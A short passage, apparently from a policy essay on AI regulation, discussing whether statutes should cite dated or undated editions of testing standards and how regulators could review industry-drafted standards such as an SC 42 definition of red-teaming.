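The statute must also specify which edition of a standard applies. The *Overview of testing AI systems* follows the usual convention for citing standards, in which a dated reference means that edition only and an undated reference means the latest. A law with a dated reference will slowly become obsolete, but an undated reference would let a committee of private experts change a legal duty, and many of those experts may work for the companies bound by it.

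Schuett and colleagues worry about industry-dominated standards bodies, and suggest that regulators keep the power to decide whether following a standard counts as complying with the law. The regulator could then review each edition before approving it. If SC 42 defines red-teaming to include replaying a fixed list of prompts, for instance, the regulator could accept the rest of the standard and keep the statute's requirement that testers adapt their attempts.
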